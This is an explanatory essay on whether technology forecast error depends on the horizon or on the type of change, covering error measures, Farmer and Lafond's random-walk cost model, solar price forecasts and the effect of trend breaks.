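# Does forecast accuracy depend on the horizon or on the type of change being forecast?

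## The question and the terms it needs

Technological forecasting is the practice of predicting when a technology will appear, how well it will perform, what it will cost or how quickly people will adopt it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern discipline to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces by a group under Theodore von Kármán. It also gives the usual rule of thumb that a forecast is generally more uncertain the further ahead it reaches.

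Some forecasts fit that rule badly. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published forecasts for the year 2000, and judges rated about 80 percent of those on computing and communications as correct. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, attributed this success to trends already visible in 1967. In 2021, paid forecasters expected AI systems to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

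Cases like these suggest that the type of change matters more than the distance in time. Forecasters can predict a steady trend decades ahead, but a change of method can ruin a forecast made only a year earlier. Two hand-picked cases cannot settle the question, because another pair could suggest the opposite. The tasks also differed, since Kahn and Wiener had to predict which innovations would arrive, while the MATH forecasters had to predict a score on a fixed date. A proper test needs fixed definitions of time, change and error.

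### Horizon, origin and types of change

The origin of a forecast is the date someone makes it. Its horizon is the time from the origin to the date the forecast is about, so a 2010 forecast of solar prices in 2025 has a horizon of fifteen years. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav calls this span the "range" and uses "horizon" for the span at which forecasts become no better than chance. The National Research Council committee called forecasts short-term if they looked up to five years ahead and long-term if they looked beyond about ten, whereas niplav's short-term forecasts all resolve within a year.

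A steady trend is a quantity that changes at a roughly constant percentage rate, with some noise from year to year. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys runs 10, 21, 39, 82, 158, 322 over six successive years, roughly doubling each year. The drift of this series is the average yearly change in its logarithm, here 0.69, and its volatility is the standard deviation of those yearly changes, here roughly 0.05. The rate of a steady trend can be low, or even close to zero. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point out that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, while the inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term direction.

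A break is a lasting departure from the earlier trend. In a level jump, the quantity moves at once and then resumes its old rate. For example, the series 10, 20, 40, 160, 320, 640 quadruples in a single year and then goes back to doubling. In a slope change, the rate becomes faster or slower, as in 10, 20, 40, 160, 640, 2,560, where the quadrupling continues. The two series are identical through the fourth value, so a forecaster who has just seen the 160 knows that something has happened but cannot tell from the numbers which kind of break it was.

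Saturation is a gradual slope change caused by a ceiling. For example, the percentage of factories using a new process might run 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91 in successive years. The percentage doubles each year at first but grows by only about 8 percent in the last year, because few factories are left to adopt the process. Plotted over time, the series makes an S-curve. The ratio of users to non-users roughly doubles every year throughout, which is a steady trend, but the trend looks broken to anyone who extrapolates the percentage. Forecasters have long used this regularity. The Gompertz and Fisher-Pry methods fit growth curves to past data to estimate when a product is nearing maturity and a successor is likely to replace it. The difficulty is that the forecaster has to know where the ceiling is.

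A paradigm shift is the replacement of the underlying method or design, as when electric motors took over from steam engines in factories. It may or may not show up as a break in the data. Suppose an old design's performance is 10, 20, 40, 80, 95, 99 in successive years, and a new design enters in the fourth year and reaches 60, 160, 320. The best performance on the market is then 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, which has no break even though the last two figures come from the new design. Sales of the old design over the same years might be 500, 520, 540, 560, 90, 10, which does have a break. The type of change therefore depends on which quantity someone measures, and knowing that a technology is going through a paradigm shift does not tell a forecaster which trends may break.

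### Ways to measure error

Log error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and the forecast value:

log error = ln(actual) − ln(forecast) = ln(actual / forecast)

If the forecast was 160 and the actual value was 320, the log error is 0.69. If the actual value was 80, the log error is −0.69. An error of a factor of two is therefore the same size in either direction. It is also the same size for a price in cents as for a count in billions, so forecasts of very different things can be pooled.

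Timing error is the number of years by which a forecast level or event came early or late. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, subtracts the forecast date from the date of the event. If a forecaster expected a technology in 1990 and it emerged in 1987, the signed error is −3 years and the absolute error is 3 years. On a smooth, steady trend, the size of the timing error is the size of the log error divided by the size of the drift, so a forecast of a slow trend can be close on the value but many years off on the date. An error of a factor of two amounts to one year for a quantity that doubles annually and about ten years for one that grows 7 percent a year.

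Many old forecasts predict events rather than quantities. The crudest score for these is the share of events that happened. Mullins also uses a stricter score, which counts a forecast as successful if the event falls within 30 percent of the forecast's time frame on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. The tolerance widens with the horizon, so a 1990 forecast of an event in 2020 succeeds if the event comes between 2011 and 2029. If timing errors grow in proportion to the horizon, the success rate under this rule stays the same, and a reader who looks only at that rate will conclude that longer horizons don't make forecasts less accurate.

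The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In an example from niplav, a forecaster who gave a 10 percent chance of rain on a day that stayed dry scores 0.01, and one who gave a 30 percent chance scores 0.09. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

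These measures can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose that in 2010 a battery scores 10 on a performance index, and Ana and Ben forecast its rise to 100. Ana expects it to reach 100 in 2015, while Ben expects 60 in 2015 and 100 in 2019. The score actually rises to 95 by 2015, then slows and reaches 100 only in 2020.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log error for the 2015 level (actual 95) | −0.05 | 0.46 | Ana |
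| Timing error for reaching 100 (actual 2020) | 5 years | 1 year | Ben |
| Did the predicted event happen at all? | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Brier score, "at least 90 by the end of 2015" (Ana says 70%, Ben 10%) | 0.09 | 0.81 | Ana |
| Brier score, "at least 100 by the end of 2018" (Ana says 90%, Ben 40%) | 0.81 | 0.16 | Ben |

Even within a single measure, the ranking reverses depending on the threshold in the question. This also happens with real forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that occurred. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

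How much weight each measure deserves depends on what the forecast is for. A utility that will buy solar panels in 2030 cares about the price that year, so log error is the natural measure. A regulator who must have rules ready before a product reaches the market cares about the date of its release.

### Three hypotheses

People usually state the rule of thumb and its rival loosely. If we state both precisely, we can test them, and a third claim that combines them, against a record of past forecasts.

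Under the horizon-only hypothesis, error grows with time in the same way for every type of change. Two forecasts with the same horizon should be about equally wrong on average, even if one concerns a smooth cost curve and the other a field in upheaval. The National Research Council's rule of thumb is similar, but the committee did not treat the horizon as the only factor. It noted that suitable time frames differ between software and agricultural genetics, and that extrapolation becomes harder when the forces behind a trend change.

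The type-only hypothesis holds that error depends only on the type of change, not on elapsed time. Albright comes closest to it in advising forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies. Taken literally, this is a strong claim even for steady trends, because it requires that a bad year have no lasting effect. Farmer and Lafond argue that technology costs behave differently, and that each year's shock persists in all later values.

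The interaction hypothesis holds that the type of change determines how fast forecast error grows with time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) offer the closest published statement of it in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They present the view that predictability tends to decline over time but that "its rate of descent is variable", which is more nuanced than the view of sceptics who regard long-range geopolitical forecasting as quixotic.

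The table illustrates the differences with invented numbers. It gives the typical size of the log error for a steady trend and for a break-prone quantity, meaning one for which there is good reason, at the forecast origin, to expect breaks.

| Hypothesis | Steady trend, 1 year | Steady trend, 10 years | Break-prone, 1 year | Break-prone, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-only | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
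| Type-only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interaction | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

A clear difference between types at the same horizon would count against horizon-only, and error that rises with the horizon within one type would count against type-only. Both findings together would not prove interaction, because horizon and type might each add a fixed amount of error regardless of the other. Interaction also requires the gap between the types to widen as the horizon lengthens, as it does in the bottom row, from 0.12 to 1.2.

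### Why time and type are entangled

A longer horizon gives more time for a break to occur. If a quantity has a 5 percent chance of a break in any given year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one break is 5 percent over one year, about 40 percent over ten and about 79 percent over thirty. A set of thirty-year forecasts will therefore contain far more broken trends than a set of one-year forecasts on the same subjects.

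This can produce a misleading curve. Suppose that forecasts with no break between origin and target date are off by 0.1 at every horizon, and that forecasts with a break are off by 0.7 at every horizon. The horizon then has no effect of its own, which is the type-only hypothesis. Yet an analyst who averages the errors by horizon will find 0.13 at one year, 0.34 at ten and 0.57 at thirty, and may well report that error grows with the horizon. The report would be true, and the average is the right figure for a forecaster at the origin, who cannot know whether a break is coming. But the horizon would be the wrong explanation for the failures, since the average rises only because a larger share of the longer forecasts span a break.

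Sorting forecasts by type of change can be circular. If an analyst calls a trend steady because it turned out to hold, forecasts of steady trends succeed by definition, and the type-only answer is never tested. The label has to rest on what someone could have known at the origin. Farmer and Lafond meet this requirement only in part. They ran a hindcast on the unit costs of 53 technologies, making forecasts with a fixed rule from past data only and then comparing them with what followed. They kept series with obvious breaks, but they had first dropped the technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the available record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones those would be. They concluded that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to defeat forecasting. Their evidence covers only the costs of technologies that did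 improve and had cost records spanning a number of years. It carries less weight for inventions that have no track record at the origin.

### Why the answer matters

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asked, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be and how much anyone should rely on them. The answers differ under the three hypotheses. Suppose a planner can tolerate being wrong by a factor of two, a log error of 0.69, and assume for simplicity that the errors in the table grow linearly wherever they grow. Under horizon-only, the planner needs one cutoff of about eleven years for all forecasts. Under type-only, the planner needs no cutoff, because forecasts of steady trends are accurate enough at any horizon and forecasts of break-prone quantities are too inaccurate to use even for next year. Under interaction, each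 quantity has its own cutoff, about 23 years for the steady trend and less than five for the break-prone one.

The remedies also differ. A planner whose errors come from slowly accumulating noise can shorten the planning period or widen the margins. If most of the error comes from breaks, a shorter plan only lowers the chance of encountering one, and it may be more useful to watch for signs of a new method and postpone decisions that would be hard to undo.

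## How error grows along a steady trend

Noise accumulates in a forecast even if the trend never breaks. The rate depends on how noisy the trend has been and how many years of it are on record, both of which a forecaster can measure when making the forecast. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this growth and checked it against the cost histories of 53 technologies. The formula gives a baseline for how wrong a trend forecast should be when nothing unusual happens.

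### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log cost, μ is the drift (negative when costs fall) and n is the shock. The shocks average zero, their standard deviation K is the volatility, and in the simplest version each year's shock is independent of the others. The effects of shocks persist, so a shortage of materials that makes a product 10 percent more expensive this year also raises the best guess for every later year by 10 percent. Someone who draws a regression line through the same data assumes instead that the cost will return to the line after a bad year.

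To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of the last m yearly changes:

forecast = y(t) + μ̂τ, where μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

Only the first and last costs in the record affect the estimated drift μ̂, because the costs between them cancel out. Suppose a product cost $100 five years ago and costs $61 now. Its log cost has fallen by an average of 0.099 a year, and the forecast for ten years ahead is about $23. If the product cost $66 now, the forecast would be about $29. An 8 percent difference in the current cost leads to a 27 percent difference in the forecast, because the current cost sets the starting point and also affects the slope.

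The log error of this forecast has two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)]

The bracket holds the shocks that arrive after the origin. Each has variance K², so τ of them have variance τK². The other part comes from misestimating the drift. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the mistake by τ, which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

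expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At much shorter horizons, new shocks cause most of the error, and the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. At horizons longer than the record, the misestimated drift causes most of the error, which grows almost in proportion to the horizon. The table gives the standard error (the square root of the expected squared error) as a multiple of the yearly volatility.

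| Horizon | Drift known exactly | Drift from 5 yearly changes | Drift from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility. When Farmer and Lafond divide the errors by an estimated volatility, the expected square of the scaled errors rises by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of yearly changes used in the estimate. The factor is 2 for five changes and about 1.07 for 33. The scaled errors follow Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution.

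The formula does not include the drift, so a fast trend and a slow one are equally predictable in logarithms if they are equally noisy. But noise varies widely between technologies. Farmer and Lafond list a volatility of 0.02 for US milk production and 0.24 for transistors, which makes transistor costs harder to forecast one year ahead than milk costs 20 years ahead. With five yearly changes, the standard error is 0.02 × 10.0 = 0.20, or about 22 percent, for the 20-year milk forecast and 0.24 × 1.10 = 0.26, or about 30 percent, for the one-year transistor forecast.

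Rounding does not produce this result. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) give the milk volatility as 0.023, which raises the 20-year error only to 0.23. They also note that the milk series measures performance instead of cost. A longer record would widen the contrast. Using all 79 years of milk data would halve the 20-year error to about 0.10, while extra data hardly improve a one-year forecast.

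### When one bad year leads to another

Real shocks tend to come in runs. One reason is that annual figures are usually averages over the year, so a price rise in November has little effect on this year's average but a full effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year's change:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

If θ is 0.63 and a shock raises the log cost by 0.10 this year, it adds another 0.063 next year. The forecaster still uses the simple rule, but the expected squared error becomes

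K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

When θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. Raising θ to 0.63, with five yearly changes, increases the standard error at 20 years from 10.0 to 13.1 volatilities but barely changes it at one year.

With the correction, the 20-year milk forecast and the one-year transistor forecast both have errors of about 0.26. The uncorrected figure is probably more accurate for milk, because Farmer and Lafond estimate a θ of only 0.04 for that series, but the resulting gap between milk and transistors is too small to rely on much. The safer conclusion is that a twelvefold difference in volatility can offset a twentyfold difference in horizon.

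### Testing the formula on past costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the error formula with hindcasts. For each technology they took six consecutive annual costs, which give five yearly changes, estimated the drift and volatility, and forecast every later year on record. They repeated this after moving the origin forward one year at a time, which produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. The short window made the forecasts poor, but it provided the large number needed for the test.

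They divided each error by the volatility estimated when the forecast was made, so that they could pool errors for products as different as laser diodes and beer. The squared errors grew with the horizon τ roughly as τ + τ²/m. The simple random walk predicted a curve of the right shape, but with squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predictions match the real errors across nearly the whole range of horizons.

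Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit these same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was about 0.25, and they rejected that value in statistical tests as too low to explain the forecast errors. Something else may therefore be adding to the errors, and they leave open whether the model is correctly specified. Still, one value of θ fit all twenty horizons, and it could easily have failed to. The errors also shrank about as predicted when Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window to as many as 16 yearly changes. If drifts changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

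Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they found some evidence, from far fewer data, that the forecasts were slightly optimistic, meaning that costs fell less than the trend implied. Only nine of the 53 technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern, but the long-horizon results still depend on the same few long records.

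The sample is also favourable because it leaves out 13 technologies without clear improvement, among them crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. These are more typical than the 53 that remained. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies.

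A constant cost can be easier to forecast over long periods than a falling one. Way and colleagues model coal, oil and gas prices as eventually drifting back towards a long-run average, so shocks fade and the forecast error stops growing. If a tenth of any deviation disappears each year and the forecaster knows the average, the standard error is 2.15 times the yearly volatility at ten years and only 2.28 times at twenty. This small increase comes close to what the type-only hypothesis requires of a steady trend. For improving technologies, error clearly grows with time.

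### Faster trends, noisier costs and earlier dates

Nothing in the random-walk model links a technology's drift to its volatility, but the data do. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

where the rate is the yearly fall in log cost. The line accounts for 87 percent of the variation in volatility. They knew of no prior reason to expect it. One possibility they raise is that investment in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return, and another is that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Individual technologies can sit well off the line. It gives about 0.10 for solar modules, which actually have a volatility of 0.15, and 0.40 for transistors, which have 0.24.

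The costs of fast-improving technologies tend to be harder to forecast, but the dates when they will reach a given cost are often easier, because a faster trend makes up the same error in log cost in less time.

This reverses the ranking of milk and transistors, whose log costs fall by about 0.02 and 0.50 a year, respectively. The log errors below come from the simple formula with five yearly changes. Each timing error is the log error divided by the yearly fall in log cost.

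| Forecast | Standard log error | Equivalent timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, 1 year ahead | 0.02 | 1.1 years |
| Milk, 20 years ahead | 0.20 | 10 years |
| Transistors, 1 year ahead | 0.26 | 0.5 years |
| Transistors, 20 years ahead | 2.4 | 4.8 years |

A 20-year forecast of transistor costs is typically wrong by a factor of 11, but costs reach the forecast level within five years of the predicted date. A 20-year forecast of milk costs is typically within about a fifth of the right value, but the date is off by ten years. Converting errors in value into errors in time works best for fast, smooth trends. The volatility of milk costs is as large as their drift, so one bad year can cancel a year of progress, and costs may cross the same level several times.

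The ratio of fitted volatility to the rate of improvement is 0.76 + 0.02/rate, which is 0.80 for a technology that improves by 0.50 a year, 0.96 at 0.10 and 1.76 at 0.02. For ten-year forecasts from five yearly changes, those ratios imply timing errors of about 4.4, 5.3 and 9.6 years. The corresponding log errors are 2.2, 0.53 and 0.19. The fastest and slowest technologies therefore differ by a factor of eleven in log error but only about two in timing error. As a result, technologies will differ less, and the horizon will matter relatively more, in a study that scores predicted dates than in one that scores predicted costs.

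### The price of solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. They concluded that modules had roughly a 5 percent chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013.

Over 17 years the expected fall in log cost is 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which takes the median forecast to about $0.15. The simple formula gives 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8, and the correction for correlated shocks raises this to 47.4. The standard error is then 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03. The price would end above $0.82 only if the log error exceeded 1.7, or 1.65 standard errors, which has a probability of about 5 percent under a normal distribution. Without the correction the probability would be about 1.3 percent, so a modest change in the assumptions about noise makes this outcome about four times as likely.

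Module prices have since fallen faster than the median forecast. An undated page by Business Renewables Centre-Canada gives a price of about $0.10 per watt, while the median forecast for 2026 is about $0.22. The comparison is rough because the price bases may differ, but $0.10 is well within the model's 95 percent range for 2026, about $0.04 to $1.25. The price would now have to rise more than eightfold by 2030 to exceed its 2013 level.

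The cost of complete solar installations has followed a similar course. For large plants, it fell from $5,283 per kilowatt in 2010 to $691 in 2024, or about 13.5 percent a year, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, a trade-press report on data from the International Renewable Energy Agency. But Quartz reported that solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, a raw material for the cells, had become much more expensive. Shocks of this kind are routine in the model.

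A single outcome can't confirm that 5 percent was the right probability, and the range was so wide that almost any plausible price would have been consistent with the forecast. The evidence for the method comes from the thousands of hindcasts.

### Does production predict costs better than time?

The random walk uses only past costs and the passage of time. Many engineers and economists prefer the experience curve, or Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936. The rival assumption, that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

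Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies. At each forecast origin, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. This is typical of models with too many parameters for a short record.

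The errors of the remaining formulas grew at about the same rate, with the square root of the absolute log error rising by about 0.025 a year. If the square root started at 0.30, the log error would be 0.09 at first, about 0.30 after ten years and 0.64 after twenty, so the figure does not mean an error of 2.5 percent a year. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast with any of the formulas.

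Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using the random-walk approach. They gave the Wright's-law forecasts the actual future production, which no real forecaster would know, yet these forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the time-based ones. Their explanation extends Sahal's 1979 argument that if cumulative production grows at a steady percentage rate, a law based on production and a law based on time predict the same thing. For solar modules, log cost fell by 0.121 a year while the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of the two, 0.38, corresponds to a cost reduction of about 23 percent per doubling of cumulative production, and the two laws give almost identical forecasts.

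Cumulative production is smoother than annual production because each year adds only a small amount to a large total. In the magnesium industry, annual production had a volatility of 0.63, compared with 0.21 for cumulative production. Steady growth makes forecasting easier but makes it hard to find out which law is right. If production suddenly sped up, only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in costs, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to distinguish the two laws.

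The experience curve is more useful for policy questions, such as what would happen to costs if a government doubled its orders, but it needs more care with young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that projections for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, change materially depending on whether producers in different regions learn from each other, even with the same assumed learning rate.

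### How forecasters missed a steady trend

Forecasters may miss a trend that a simple rule can follow. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar investment costs for 2010 to 2020. Nine teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, which are large computer models of the economy, energy use and climate. Costs fell by 15 percent a year, but the projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent.

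Under the average projection, a system costing $100 in 2010 would cost about $77 in 2020, nearly four times the $20 implied by the actual fall. Extending the long-run decline in module prices of about 10 percent a year would have given a forecast of $35. That is still too high by a factor of about 1.8, but the log error of 0.57 is within the standard error of roughly 0.7 that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for a ten-year forecast of module prices.

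The modelling teams' assumptions about solar power were poor predictions, even if the teams presented their results as projections of what would follow from those assumptions, not as forecasts. Way and colleagues acknowledge this distinction. Many models set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. The teams also limited how fast solar power could expand. Both restrictions had a practical purpose, because a model that combines falling costs with perfect foresight will otherwise build solar plants impossibly fast. According to Way and colleagues, a forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the model projections from that time.

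Experts asked directly for their own estimates have done no better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs with those from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies, including solar modules, over horizons of at most ten years. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, the laws' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their ranges were much more likely to contain it. The experts generally gave narrower ranges.

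Overconfidence of this kind is common in the field. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give. Solar forecasters may also have feared ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall within ten years, which is almost exactly what happened between 2010 and 2020.

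Caution about falling costs cannot fully explain the errors, because forecasters have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In both cases, past costs showed the right direction of change. Forecasters still tend to discount that record, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar power and batteries remain too pessimistic.

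Experts may be more useful when there is no cost record to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation must be customised, rather than estimating costs. The researchers convert these ratings into a likely rate of improvement using the history of similar technologies. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The researchers made this check in hindsight, so it does not show how well the method predicts costs that are still unknown.

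Meng and colleagues found that every method they compared, whether based on experts or on data, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. They suspect structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Solar costs, for example, fell by 15 percent a year for ten years, after a long period of falling by about 10 percent a year. The underlying rate could have changed, or it could have stayed the same during a run of favourable shocks. A few years into that decade, a forecaster who looked only at prices could not reliably tell which.

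## What a break in the trend does to the error

The random-walk model assumes that the drift never changes. If solar costs began to fall faster after 2010, that assumption was wrong, and the error formula left out part of the risk. Adding breaks to the model shows how much error each kind of break causes and whether that error grows with the horizon.

### Breaks that come after the forecast

Suppose a break comes just after the origin. A level jump of J in the log value leaves every later value J away from where it would have been:

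error from a level jump = J

A jump that doubles the quantity adds 0.69 to the log error whether the horizon is one year or thirty. It also changes the timing error by a fixed amount, which is the jump's log size (here 0.69) divided by the size of the drift.

In a slope change, the drift itself moves by s, and the forecast falls further behind every year:

error from a slope change = sτ

The log cost of transistors fell by about 0.50 a year. If it began to fall half as fast, s would be 0.25. The actual cost would be 28 percent above the forecast after one year and twelve times the forecast after ten.

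A forecaster does not know whether or when a break will come, so the formula has to average over the possibilities. Assume that slope changes arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, are as likely to speed up the trend as to slow it, and have sizes with variance s². A change that arrives u years after the origin has τ − u years to build up, so it adds s²(τ − u)² to the expected squared error. Summing over all arrival times gives

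added squared error = λs² ∫₀^τ (τ − u)² du = λs²τ³/3

Level jumps of variance J² that arrive at the same rate λ add only λJ²τ to the expected squared error. Like the K²τ from ordinary shocks, this term grows in proportion to τ, so random jumps act like extra volatility. If the forecaster's record contains a representative number of jumps, the volatility estimate already includes them.

Doubling the horizon multiplies the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from shocks and jumps by about 1.4, from a misestimated drift by 2, and from slope changes by about 2.8. The gap in error between a steady trend and one prone to slope changes therefore widens with the horizon, as the interaction hypothesis predicts.

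An example shows how large the effect can be. It uses the volatility for transistors, 0.24, and invented values for the slope changes, which arrive once every twenty years on average (λ = 0.05) and have a typical size of s = 0.25. It assumes that the forecaster knows the drift at the origin exactly.

| Horizon | Squared error from shocks | Squared error from slope changes | Typical log error, shocks only | Typical log error, both |
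|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 5 years | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 10 years | 0.58 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| 20 years | 1.15 | 8.33 | 1.07 | 3.08 |

Beyond about seven years, changes in the trend's slope add more to the forecast error than ordinary shocks do. They add almost nothing to the error of a one-year forecast, even though the yearly risk of a break is the same throughout.

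The averages combine two very different groups of forecasts. Over ten years, about 60 percent of forecasts see no change in the trend's slope, and these are typically wrong by a factor of two. The other 40 percent do see a change and are typically wrong by a factor of six. The method therefore seems much safer when judged by its median forecast than by its average squared error.

### Breaks already in the data

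*Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006), a survey for the *Handbook of Economic Forecasting*, distinguishes breaks that come after a forecast from those already in the data. A break in the data can still cause large errors, because the forecaster estimates the drift from an average that includes data from before and after the break.

Suppose the slope changed j years before the origin and the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes. Only j of those changes reflect the new slope. The estimate misses the rest of the shift, so the error is

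sτ(1 − j/m)

With a five-year window and a change two years ago, the estimate misses 60 percent of the change. If s is 0.25, a ten-year forecast is off by 1.5 in natural log units, or a factor of 4.5. This error shrinks each year but disappears only when the last of the old data leaves the window.

A level jump in the window causes a different error. The forecast starts from the right place because the latest value already includes the jump, but the average counts the jump as normal progress. This adds J/m to the estimated drift and produces an error of −Jτ/m, which grows with the horizon, whereas a jump after the origin causes a constant error. If a quantity has doubled in a single jump during the past five years, and the window covers those years, a ten-year forecast will be too high by a factor of four.

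A forecaster who knew which kind of break had occurred would avoid both mistakes, but it takes time to tell from the data. If the old drift is known and the new slope has lasted n years, the standard error of the new average is K/√n, where K is the volatility. A shift of size s reaches two standard errors when n = (2K/s)². With a volatility of 0.24 and a shift of 0.25, that takes almost four years. For solar power, the drift moved from about −0.10 to −0.16 a year. With the volatility of 0.15 found for module prices, distinguishing a change like that from chance would take more than twenty years.

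A shorter window drops the data from before the break sooner but gives a noisier estimate. The next table shows the typical error in the estimated drift, again with a volatility of 0.24 and a shift of 0.25. Multiplying this error by the horizon gives the error in the forecast.

| Years in the average | Slope changed two years ago | No slope change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
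| 10 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Mean of the three estimates | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Cutting the window from ten years to two reduces the error modestly if the slope has changed and doubles it if the slope has not. Averaging the three estimates does better than any single window after a break and adds little error when there is no break. Pesaran and Pick (2008), in *Forecasting Random Walks Under Drift Instability*, derived this advantage in general for random walks whose drift or volatility changes. Averaging over windows reduced both the bias and the typical error for all but the smallest breaks.

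Another approach, used by Castle, Doornik and Hendry in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, is to treat a run of growing one-step errors with the same sign as the signal of a slope change. Their method first corrects the forecasts for recent errors, then replaces those corrections with a new trend. The signal is clearest for forecasts that keep returning to a fitted line, because their errors grow each year. A random-walk forecast starts again from the latest value, so its one-step errors stay about the same size after a slope change.

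### Forecast failure in economics

Economists met this problem when their models forecast much worse than past performance had suggested. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, call this forecast failure and trace it to the traditional theory's assumptions that the model represents the economy well and that the economy keeps much the same structure. If both were true, the model that best fits past data would generally forecast best, and accuracy would decline as the horizon lengthened. In practice, simple extrapolation tended to beat large econometric systems in forecasting competitions, and averaging several models' forecasts often helped.

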